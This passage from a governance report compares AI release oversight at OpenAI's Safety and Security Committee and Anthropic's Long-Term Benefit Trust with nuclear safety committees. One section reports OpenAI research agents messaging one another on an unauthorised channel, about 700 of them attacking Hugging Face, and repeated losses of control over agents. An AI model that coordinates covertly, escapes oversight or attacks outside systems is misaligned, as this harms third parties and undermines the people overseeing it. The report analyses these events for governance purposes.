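Stock listing was a natural way to enforce rules about accounts, which were meant to protect people who buy shares, but it would be a poor way to enforce rules about AI. Rule 10A-3 covers only companies with listed securities, not every company that files reports with the SEC. OpenAI and Anthropic both trained frontier models for years as private companies, so a rule tied to listing would not have applied to them. Delisting is also the wrong penalty, because it hurts shareholders, including those who had nothing to do with the decision, while the company can keep offering the model to customers.

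Companies can leave the stock market too, and some did after Sarbanes-Oxley. According to Coates and Srinivasan, 370 companies withdrew their shares from SEC registration in 2002–2004 without being bought out, compared with 114 in 1998–2001. They tended to be small and doing poorly, and the Act may not have been the only cause. A leading AI developer that needed public investors would probably accept a safety committee to get them, but one with patient private backers could avoid the requirement by never listing.

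A legislature could attach the duty to something else:

| Hook | Developers covered | How to avoid it | What a company risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock listing | Those with shares on a US exchange | Stay private or list abroad | Its place on the exchange |
| Licence | All that train or release frontier models in the jurisdiction | Move the work or withdraw from the market | Permission to operate |
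| Size threshold | Those above a set level of computing power or revenue | Stay just below the line | Whatever penalty the law provides |
| Government contract | Those that sell to the government | Give up the sales | The contract |

A licence puts the most pressure on a company, because it can't legally do the work without one. Banking is a partial precedent, since banks must follow banking rules whether or not they are listed on a stock exchange. Rules adopted in 1992 required banks to report on their internal controls, and a later study found that their provisions for bad loans then predicted loan write-offs more accurately. But licensing requires a regulator with enough expertise to grant and withdraw licences. Setting up such a regulator is a much larger project than requiring a committee, and a regulator that capable might want to judge the models itself.

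A contract condition is probably the quickest to introduce, because the government can set its own requirements for suppliers. It is also the easiest to lose, because a later administration could drop it and officials who want a new model urgently have a reason to waive it. It would not cover developers that sell only to consumers and businesses.

A size threshold fits the proposal best because it applies to both private and listed companies, and California, New York and Illinois have already defined one. After Sarbanes-Oxley, however, some companies kept their market value under a $75 million threshold to avoid an expensive audit of their internal controls. An AI developer might similarly keep a training run just below the limit or split its business between affiliates, so the law would need to count affiliates together and let a regulator update the limit as training methods improve.

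A threshold determines which companies must have a committee, but the law also needs a way to enforce that duty. A legislature could borrow from licensing without creating a full licence. New York and Illinois bar large developers from operating a frontier model there without a disclosure statement. They could require the statement to certify that the developer has a safety committee meeting the legal standard, and treat any statement without that certification as invalid. The present fine of $1,000 a day is too small to deter a frontier developer, so the states would also need a much larger fine or a court order stopping the release.

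## The power to stop a release: OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can directly stop a product's release, a power that audit committees lack. This power rests on a board resolution from September 2024 and on promises that OpenAI made a year later to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who could otherwise have fought its plan to restructure. Although no statute grants the SSC this power, it is probably the closest American equivalent to the committee a statute would create. In 2026 it faced a serious security incident, two pauses in training and the release of the first model OpenAI had rated Critical.

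### Two earlier checks

OpenAI started as a nonprofit and later moved its commercial work into a company that the nonprofit controlled. That control allowed the nonprofit's directors to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats. The episode set off the company's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*.

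Dismissing a chief executive is a poor way to control releases. It is so drastic that directors will rarely do it over one model, and in this case staff and investors had enough leverage to reverse it. The directors were also badly informed. Helen Toner, one of those who lost their seats, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

OpenAI and Microsoft also ran a joint Deployment Safety Board, meant to approve major releases of OpenAI's models. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on users in India without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied it. On Kokotajlo's account, the board was rightly charged with approving models before release, but Microsoft went ahead without it and suffered no penalty.

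### How the committee became independent

OpenAI formed the SSC on 28 May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board. Its first members were Bret Taylor, who chaired it, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June. Altman was still a member when OpenAI added Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University.

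In September 2024, after the committee's 90-day review, OpenAI made the SSC an independent oversight committee with authority to delay launches over safety concerns, Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*. Kolter became chair, and Altman, the chief executive, left. It would have been hard to call the committee independent with Altman on it, because he makes the release decisions it reviews.

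The nonprofit's board set out the committee's new authority in a written consent dated 15 September 2024. OpenAI has never published that document, but the later agreements with the attorneys general refer to it.

### What the attorneys general secured

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC) and leave the nonprofit to run charitable projects. The nonprofit would have had no more say over the company than any minority shareholder, according to the *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the plan.

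The attorneys general had leverage because they supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general legally represents the beneficiaries of charities, and OpenAI's charitable mission names all of humanity as the beneficiary. Delaware's Kathy Jennings reviewed the plan for about a year with her own lawyers and a financial adviser, and coordinated with Rob Bonta of California. In late October 2025 both agreed not to object, in return for a list of commitments. The terms appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

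Under these commitments the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps control of the PBC. It alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them. The SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board, so it is outside the company whose models it reviews and has no automatic authority over that company's staff. The California agreement therefore requires the two organisations to sign a contract that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security.

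The committee's strongest power under the agreements is to require the company to reduce a risk by measures "up to and including halting the release of models", "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release".

Suppose staff rate a new model High for biological weapons and find that its safeguards meet the company's standard, and the chief executive accepts the remaining risk. OpenAI's framework then allows the company to release the model to customers. The SSC can still hold it back without having to show that anyone broke a rule. That power partly makes up for the lack of common standards in AI safety, since the committee need not accept the standards that management wrote.

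The committee has a veto over management. Its position against the Foundation's full board is weaker, because the California agreement is ambiguous about whether the board may take this power back. One sentence commits OpenAI to preserving the committee's authority to halt releases. The next requires the Foundation to notify the attorney general before any material change to that authority, but it doesn't require consent or set a notice period, whereas a change to the company's mission or control requires at least 21 days' notice. A judge might have to decide how far the board could reduce the committee's powers.

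The chair must be a director of the Foundation and may not be a director of the PBC, but the agreements do not extend this rule to the other members. The chair may attend every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees as an observer, and receives the information the PBC's directors regularly receive, plus anything further they get about safety and security. These rights are generous, but they depend on what management tells the PBC's board. The agreement gives the chair no separate right to hear of a problem that those directors haven't been told about.

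The last important term requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. They may not balance it against shareholders' interests, as other PBC directors would. The same rule covers everything the SSC's members do in that role. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, so a director who sincerely thinks humanity benefits from getting a powerful model quickly can still approve a quick release without breaking this rule.

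If the company released a model that the SSC had refused, the Foundation could sue under the contract or dismiss the PBC's directors. But nearly all the Foundation's directors are also the PBC's directors, so they would be suing or dismissing themselves. The attorneys general are more likely to enforce the refusal. Disputes under the California agreement go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing, so OpenAI cannot drop these commitments on its own, as it could a company policy.

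### Two requests for delay

The best public evidence that the committee has used its power is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued the company over its move away from its nonprofit origins. Not For Private Gain (2026) quoted the transcript in a review of OpenAI's first year under the agreements. Kolter recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for information or more data before its final review, and that it had met no pushback.

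The two formal delays in this testimony are some evidence against a criticism made at the time of the restructuring. The consumer advocate Robert Weissman called the nonprofit's control illusory, saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

OpenAI has not released the facts needed to judge how much these delays prove. Kolter did not identify the models in the quoted testimony, and a delay of two days would mean something very different from a delay of two months. The word "requested" also leaves it unclear whether the committee ordered the delays or asked for them as a favour. Management did not resist, so it is still unknown what would happen if it did.

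Informal delays may matter more in practice than the formal power to stop a release. If a release has to wait for the committee's final review, members can slow it by asking a question, without taking a vote or accusing anyone of carelessness. Part-time directors will find that much easier than a formal refusal, but they need to know what to ask.

### Who knew what about the Hugging Face attack

By 12 May 2026, the date on the transcript of Kolter's testimony, AI agents in OpenAI's research environment had begun leaving messages for one another on an unauthorised channel. Two months later, about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Not For Private Gain assembled the following timeline of decisions, partly from details that OpenAI released.

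| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|
| May | A team noticed agents on separate tasks messaging one another but did not understand the significance |
| 27 June | Staff responding to suspicious activity linked it to a cybersecurity evaluation, and advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required" |
| 4 July | Agents crashed an internal server, which staff then repaired |
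| 7 July | The company resumed its cybersecurity evaluations |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Only afterwards did OpenAI connect it with its own models |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI published a technical report, and two outside research groups published their own investigation |

At least two of these, letting the evaluation continue in June and restarting evaluations in July, were safety decisions of the kind the committee oversees. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the SSC about either. It has said the committee would oversee the investigation into the attack, which is a sensible job for it but comes after the harm.

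The gap has two plausible explanations. Staff may never have told the committee, in which case the chair's right to see whatever the PBC's directors see was no help, because the warning signs had not reached the directors. Or the committee may have heard something and let the work go on. The first problem would call for a rule that staff report incidents directly to the committee, and the second for different members or a stricter duty. Without knowing which happened, outsiders can't judge whether the committee failed or had no chance to act.

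The incident also exposed a problem with the wording of the committee's power. The agreements mention halting the "release" of a model, but OpenAI was not releasing these models to anyone. The broader approval right covers safety practices in "model development and deployment", which on a natural reading includes deciding whether to restart a dangerous test. But the contract that defines this right is secret. The committee would also depend on staff to tell it which tests were serious, and in June the responders saw no need to stop this one.

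California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of testing models that it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight, and of failing to follow its own internal policies. It names as defendants both the PBC and the Foundation, which was supposed to supervise the company. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The complaint also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by providing redacted documents and material that was already public.

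The allegations are unproven. OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that the suit singles out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had worked extensively and transparently on the problem since July, and pointed to its technical reports and stronger safeguards. Not For Private Gain accepts part of this. It notes that models from Anthropic and Meta had also got into other organisations' systems, but considers OpenAI's incident the most serious.

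Bonta sued under California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not under his existing agreement with OpenAI about its safety oversight, which named a court to hear disputes. Those laws let him seek penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, the surrender of profits and orders to change the company's practices. The agreement has no schedule of penalties. It also contains few duties definite enough to breach in a case like this one, because it gives the committee authority to act without specifying when the committee must use it. A statute could fill that gap by requiring the committee to review certain events and record its decision.

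### Two pauses and the release of Astra

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in the following months. The first pause, announced on 18 August, lasted two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described it as the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development in response to safety concerns. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack, although it had made them more urgent. The other reason was the early evidence that Astra might be Critical. The company restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

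During the second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them, still at the research stage, gained limited access to the internet.

OpenAI does not seem to have credited the committee with either decision to pause. The SSC may have pressed for the pauses privately, or management may have acted alone. Both pauses show that OpenAI can stop training at short notice, which matters because a committee's order to stop would be of little use if the company couldn't carry it out. Not all rivals followed. Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A committee that orders a long pause can expect to hear that a competitor has decided it doesn't need one.

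OpenAI released Astra in early September, between the two pauses. This was the most important release decision the SSC has faced so far. The Chinese technology outlet CNMO科技 reported that the committee had the final say (*OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧*, 2026).

The committee also had unusually few standards to judge the model against. The framework was meant to specify safeguards for Critical models before one existed. Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI had classified Astra as Critical without specifying them, and was improvising protections such as isolated test environments and extra monitoring. The committee's power to stop a release should be most valuable when the written rules are incomplete, because it does not depend on them. Members could have insisted on a new framework before release or set their own conditions.

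It is unclear whether they did either. OpenAI has not said publicly what the committee saw, whether it asked for changes or how it voted. CNMO科技 noted that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent run of incidents and that OpenAI had not answered journalists' questions about his position. Directors usually keep their deliberations private, so the silence does not show that the committee was idle. But the public has to take the quality of the review on trust, just after OpenAI admitted losing control of its own agents.

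### Paul Christiano joins

The week after Astra's release, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. Christiano led research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He later founded the Alignment Research Center and worked on testing frontier models for the US government. Like Kolter, he attends the PBC's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

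In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that rapid progress could lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, and that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and stressed that these were subjective estimates. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it rose to the occasion. He said that joining neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge every developer by behaviour they can verify.

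The appointment gives the committee a member who can question a technical report in detail and has already put his doubts in writing. People would notice if he resigned in protest, which gives him some influence over management regardless of the contract's terms.

It doesn't settle how far the committee's authority extends. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of Christiano's statement, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, called a power to delay releases a strong positive sign, but argued that most of the extinction risk comes from training a model and running it internally. Christiano's own reasoning also suggests this. The danger he describes begins when AI systems take over AI research, and a company could use them that way for months without releasing anything. On his account, the committee's authority over development matters more than its authority over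 releases, but its authority over development is less clearly defined.

### The dispute over the committee's independence and scope

The agreements gave the Foundation a year from the restructuring to seat a second director who served only on its board, and Christiano joined about six weeks before that deadline. The advocacy site *OpenAI Report Card* pointed out that this made two such directors out of eleven. The other nine, including Altman, sit on both boards.

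Not For Private Gain regards this overlap as the main weakness. A director who spends most board meetings on the PBC's growth may find it hard, even in good faith, to change roles and consider only the Foundation's mission. The coalition also worries about the Foundation's financial interest in the PBC, since delaying a model could slow the company's growth and leave the charity with less to give away. The Foundation holds a 26% stake, worth about $130 billion at the restructuring, and a warrant for further shares if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

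On paper, the overlap between the two boards should matter least for safety, because on safety questions directors must serve the mission and ignore the shareholders whichever board they are sitting on. But someone has to decide which questions concern safety. If the directors treat a decision to sell models to the military, or to shorten testing before a launch, as ordinary business, this special duty never applies. Not For Private Gain asked whether the SSC had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, and OpenAI has not published a definition of safety questions that would provide an answer.

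Two documents would clear up much of this: the written consent of September 2024, which sets out the committee's authority, and the contract between the Foundation and the PBC, which OpenAI had to give to California's attorney general but not to the public. The memorandum describes the approval right as "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, but only insiders know what that practice was. Keeping the committee's discussions of particular models secret may be justified, because they could reveal weaknesses to attackers, but it is hard to think of a similar reason for hiding the committee's rules.

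Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework had not been updated to reflect the agreements and did not mention the committee's power to stop a release. The company's newer Frontier Governance Framework omits the promise to halt development at the Critical level. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the newer framework, so state law does less to enforce this stricter promise.

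OpenAI does not seem to have answered the coalition point by point, but the Foundation gave OpenAI's general position when it announced Christiano's appointment. It credited the attorneys general with strengthening its governance, described the SSC as governing safety practices across all of OpenAI, and said its governance is stronger with people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions. At the Musk trial, however, Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research. He testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a grantmaking organisation. His answer is consistent with the committee's apparent lack of dedicated staff, but it is an odd description of a body that can veto the PBC's models.

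The critics' case about secrecy is stronger than their case about results. Kolter's testimony is evidence that the committee does slow releases, and a company that wanted a quiet committee would not choose Christiano. But even capable members can miss important problems if staff do not report them. Other people inside the company evidently see the SSC as a place to take complaints. Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* explained that three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October addressed their open letter to the SSC, among other bodies. OpenAI has also begun admitting outside assessors to examine its models and monitoring, a programme it announced in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

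The agreements also require the PBC to publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission. Not For Private Gain expected the first around the end of October 2026 and asked OpenAI to use it to explain when the SSC had delayed a model, what the committee had learned of the incidents before the Hugging Face attack and what resources it had. No such report appears to have come out by early December. The memorandum does not require the report to cover the committee, so OpenAI could comply by publishing one that described only its products and charitable grants.

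OpenAI also reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. The Foundation's control depends on a special class of shares, which its board can give up. The coalition has asked OpenAI to confirm that those shares and the SSC's contractual rights will remain in place after the sale.

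## The power to choose directors: Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November 2026 that it had closed its initial public offering. OpenAI is still planning its own. Anthropic kept a special class of stock that lets a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), choose most of its directors. The trustees have no general power to veto a model's release. They influence releases by electing directors and giving advice, although company policy also requires their approval for one kind of risk assessment.

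### A shareholder with no financial stake

When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it argued that AI could greatly help or harm people who have no dealings with the company, but that company law makes directors answer to shareholders, even in a public benefit corporation. To address this, Anthropic created a new kind of shareholder with votes but no interest in profit.

The trust is a "purpose trust" under Delaware law, which means it pursues an aim, whereas an ordinary trust holds property for particular people. Its aim is the same as the company's, to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three of the lawyers who designed the trust.

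Its power comes from a single Class T share. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, describes five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public and other ordinary shareholders | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
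| T | The trust | Electing and removing most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

The trust elects four of the seven directors, though one of those seats needs further approval, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which draws on the final prospectus. The founders hold a majority of the general vote, which fills the other three seats.

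The trust has five seats. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote. They must first notify the board's nominating and governance committee, whose members include Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to handle nominations. But the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company", which is exempt from that rule, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* The exemption lets Amodei sit on the committee even though she is an executive and the trust was meant to make the board more independent.

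When it announced a new trustee in July, Anthropic (2026) said that the trustees hold no equity in the company. They would therefore not lose money if a delayed release pushed down the share price. The trustees can request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Morley and colleagues listed some exceptions, which let the company protect customers' confidential information or refuse a request whose cost clearly outweighs its value.

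### From one seat to a majority

Under the 2023 plan, the trust would elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money, and would have a majority within four years. Anthropic phased in this power because it wanted time to correct an experimental design and thought a young company worked best with few people to consult. The board has since grown to seven directors, and the trust has had the right to elect four of them since February 2026.

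The trustees have been slow to use this right. They were due to elect their first director in 2023, but Jay Kreps, a software executive, did not join the board until May 2024. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, joined a year later. The trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, in April 2026, but Kreps resigned the next month.

Kreps's seat was still empty on 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong. That left three directors chosen by the trust (Hastings, Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official) and three chosen by other shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. So for more than four months the trust had the right to a majority but did not have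 one, and management would have won an evenly split vote over a release.

Two of the trust's five seats were vacant until October, when it appointed the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. He joined Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that the remaining vacancy opened in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, left to become an Anthropic executive.

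Cuéllar had been a trustee for about seven months. When Anthropic (2026) announced his appointment, it stressed that trustees have no financial stake in the company, but that rule does not cover the prospect of a job there. A trustee who hopes to be hired has a reason to avoid displeasing the people who could hire him, though nothing suggests that this prospect affected Cuéllar's work.

None of the four current trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety, although Anthropic lists it first among the kinds of expertise it wants on the trust. The first group of trustees included Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's safety committee. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) called the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body" in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Expertise in AI safety matters less when the trustees choose directors, which is largely a matter of judging people, than when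 they have to assess a technical argument about risk.

### What the trustees could do about a release

Suppose the trustees learn that management plans to release a model next week, and they think it is too dangerous. They can advise the company's leaders to wait and raise their concerns with the directors they elected, but those directors must use their own judgment and can refuse to act. If they refuse, the trustees can replace them with people who might order the chief executive to hold the model, or dismiss him, but by then the model would probably be on sale.

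Anthropic must give the trust advance notice of some major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. This gives the trustees time to act through the board, but an ordinary release does not seem to require notice.

In the S-1, Anthropic expressly denied that the trust has authority over daily management or strategy, as *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) pointed out. Some descriptions make the trust sound stronger than this. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described it as able to stop company decisions.

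In 2023 Anthropic expected the trustees to concentrate on long-range questions, such as whether its leaders had good reasons to test models carefully instead of racing to be first to market. It never presented the trust as a release committee. The power to choose directors suits the trustees' long-range task. If they pick cautious directors, and reappoint them after they have defended an expensive delay, they can change how a company behaves over several years. A legislature that wants a committee to be able to stop a particular model at short notice would need to give it a different power.

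### Who decides under the Responsible Scaling Policy

Under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic writes a Risk Report that assesses a model's dangers and explains how the company plans to deal with them. *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), an article by a specialist in AI standards, says that the chief executive and another executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with development or deployment.

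Before each release, a team of Anthropic staff also examines whether the model could help cyberattackers. The company decides case by case, and told investors that it may delay a model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. The board's safety and risk committee, whose members were Narasimhan and Liddell as of October, helps oversee this work. Both men got their seats through the trust, which gives the committee some independence from management, but helping to oversee safety is a much weaker role than that of OpenAI's committee, which can halt a release.

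The policy makes an exception when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic's systems add relatively little risk, given the risks that other developers' systems unavoidably pose. In that case, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report.

If a model could find serious software flaws and had safeguards that were easy to get round, but a rival already sold something similar, Anthropic might argue that releasing its own would give attackers little extra help. Under the policy, the company could not proceed on that argument if the trustees were unpersuaded and withheld approval. This is the closest thing the trustees have to a veto, and it is useful here because every developer in a race can cite its rivals' models to justify releasing its own. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows a similar argument but requires the company to disclose it publicly,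 not to get anyone independent to agree.

The trustees' approval is still easier to avoid than a veto would be. Someone has to judge whether a report relies "heavily" on the comparison with rivals, and management could base its argument mainly on other grounds. The company can also revise the requirement, since it is company policy. Sharma asked how management, the board and the trust would settle a disagreement, and who makes sure the company gets the approvals before it proceeds. The April 2026 revision does give the trustees some technical help by letting them request an outside review of a Risk Report.

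### Who can overrule the trust

From the start, Anthropic allowed a large enough supermajority of shareholders to change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The company called this a "failsafe". It argued that people rarely get something like this right at the first attempt, and said the required majority would rise as the trust gained power. But investors who lost patience with cautious trustees could also take away the trustees' power, if enough of them agreed.

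Since the share sale, insiders have been more likely than outside investors to do this. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Amazon and Google, the largest outside investors, have much less say because they hold Class N stock, which has no general vote. They owned about 14.6% and 13.4% of the company after the offering, before a small dilution from extra shares. Like some other suppliers, they also have contracts with Anthropic, but Zinner noted that having contractual rights does not show that a supplier has used them to apply pressure.

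Anthropic defends this arrangement by saying that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They may well be more willing than outside investors to give up revenue for safety. Employees might be too, although most of OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive when the board dismissed him in 2023. But the founders include the chief executive and the president, so some of the people the trust is supposed to check would also help decide whether to overrule it. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left.

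For three years, outsiders could not read the trust agreement. In early October, loops called on Anthropic to publish it, along with a separate voting agreement that might have required the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. Anthropic filed the trust agreement with the S-1 on 26 October, which resolved much of the complaint.

The agreement makes it hard for outside shareholders to enforce the trust's terms. Sharma found that they must have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and must keep that much until the case ends. The vote count excludes the founders' special share. Anyone who first bought shares in the public offering could not qualify before November 2027. The trustees, the company and the founders' holding company have their own rights to enforce the agreement. The agreement names no public official among them, whereas the attorneys general can hold OpenAI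 to its promises.

On the cover of the S-1, Anthropic also warned investors about its governance structure, calling it "novel" and pointing them to a section on the risks it creates. Mowshowitz thought the company played down both the danger from AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

Anthropic can afford to delay a release. It expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales, and about $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments fall due in the year after 30 September. Missed growth targets and impatient customers seem to put more pressure on the company than any shortage of cash. Sharma proposed that, before approving a launch, boards ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay, including the computing bills that would continue and the effect on executives' pay. A safety committee could use the same exercise to estimate what refusing a release would cost.

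Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year, closes with a commentary from the trust. Trustees who lost an argument with management could use it to explain the disagreement to the public, as long as the company did not control what they wrote.

### Release decisions at other developers

The safety frameworks that Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published in 2025 left release decisions to insiders. Google DeepMind relied on internal councils for safety and compliance. If a model reached a dangerous level of capability, the company would make it generally available only after an internal body had accepted a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards were adequate.

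At Microsoft, the executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, made the final decision. The company's internal audit and board oversaw the process but did not approve each model. Meta gave the decision to a leadership team, which could approve the model, ask for more testing or require better safeguards. xAI planned to assign a "risk owner" to each major danger, but did not describe a separate body that had to agree to a release. None of the four companies' frameworks required the consent of anyone independent of management.

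## Advice that must be answered: safety committees at nuclear plants

Nuclear operators in Britain and the United States have had compulsory safety committees for decades. Most of these committees can only advise, so regulators have tried to give their advice weight, mainly by requiring operators to answer it. Britain also requires operators to tell the regulator whenever they intend to reject the advice. The committees' record is some evidence of how much a safety committee can achieve without a veto.

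### Britain's licence condition 13

Any company that runs a nuclear site in Britain needs a licence with a standard set of conditions. Condition 13 requires the licensee to set up a nuclear safety committee. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Technical Inspection Guide (TIG)*, last revised in March 2026, reproduces the condition in full and sets out how inspectors should check compliance.

The committee must have at least seven members, and at least five must attend each meeting. Only one member has to be independent, but no meeting can go ahead without an independent member. A five-person meeting may therefore include four people who work for the licensee. ONR does not count anyone as independent who benefits from the licensee other than through committee fees, which rules out employees, directors, contractors and consultants.

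The condition relies more on reporting to ONR than on outside members. ONR must approve the committee's terms of reference and any later change to them. The licensee must send ONR the qualifications and experience of each new member, and must remove anyone ONR objects to. Within 14 days of every meeting, ONR receives a full record of what members discussed and advised, and it can ask for the papers they read.

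ONR does not want the committee to have a veto. Its inspectors check that the terms of reference do not even require members to "agree, endorse or approve" a proposal. Presumably this is because the licence places responsibility on the licensee, and managers who could point to the committee's signature might feel less responsible for the result.

### One plant change, from proposal to notice

For example, a power station's managers might want to replace the controls on the emergency cooling pumps with a digital system. Engineers argue in a paper that the new controls are safe, and the licensee's own specialists check the calculations because the committee is not responsible for doing so. The secretary puts the paper on the committee's agenda because ONR expects the most safety-significant changes to go to the committee.

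At the meeting, members doubt that the engineers have ruled out a software fault that could disable every pump at once. They advise the licensee to keep the old controls on half the pumps until it has done more tests. The chair takes this advice to the board or senior management.

Management decides to install the new controls on every pump without the extra tests, which would prolong an expensive shutdown. It must record its reasons in the minutes and give them to the chair, who tells the other members. Under the "reject and report" rule in condition 13(10), it must also notify ONR "as soon as practicable" that it intends to reject the advice, and explain why.

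The duty to notify ONR begins when management intends to reject the advice, so ONR should normally hear before anyone touches the pumps. Condition 13 does not make the licensee wait for a reply, but ONR has other powers, including the directions, consents and approvals listed in its *Licence condition handbook* (2017). Managers who reject advice therefore know that they are explaining themselves to an organisation that can intervene. They would also gain little by keeping quiet, because ONR will receive the record of the meeting anyway.

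ONR counts a recommendation as advice only if ignoring it could seriously harm nuclear safety or breach the licence conditions. The licensee can reject lesser points without telling anyone outside the company. This spares the regulator minor disagreements, but gives managers a reason to argue that an awkward recommendation was only a point for consideration, though an inspector who reads the minutes might notice.

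Licensees may also adopt a faster procedure for urgent safety proposals, with ONR's approval. When using it, they must consult as many committee members as practicable and bring the matter to a full meeting at the earliest opportunity. ONR forbids them to use it for operational or commercial convenience.

ONR warns that a licensee can follow the condition without having an effective committee, and it expects each licensee to review its committee periodically. The review should cover the quality and timing of the papers, how well the chair runs meetings, and whether members prepare and contribute. ONR's inspectors may also sit in on a meeting.

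There seems to be no public count of how often licensees reject advice, and such a count would be hard to interpret. A low number could mean that managers take the advice seriously, or that members avoid giving advice they expect managers to reject.

### Review boards and safety engineers in the United States

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wrote review committees into each plant's technical specifications, which are part of its operating licence. The specifications for Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, provided for two boards.

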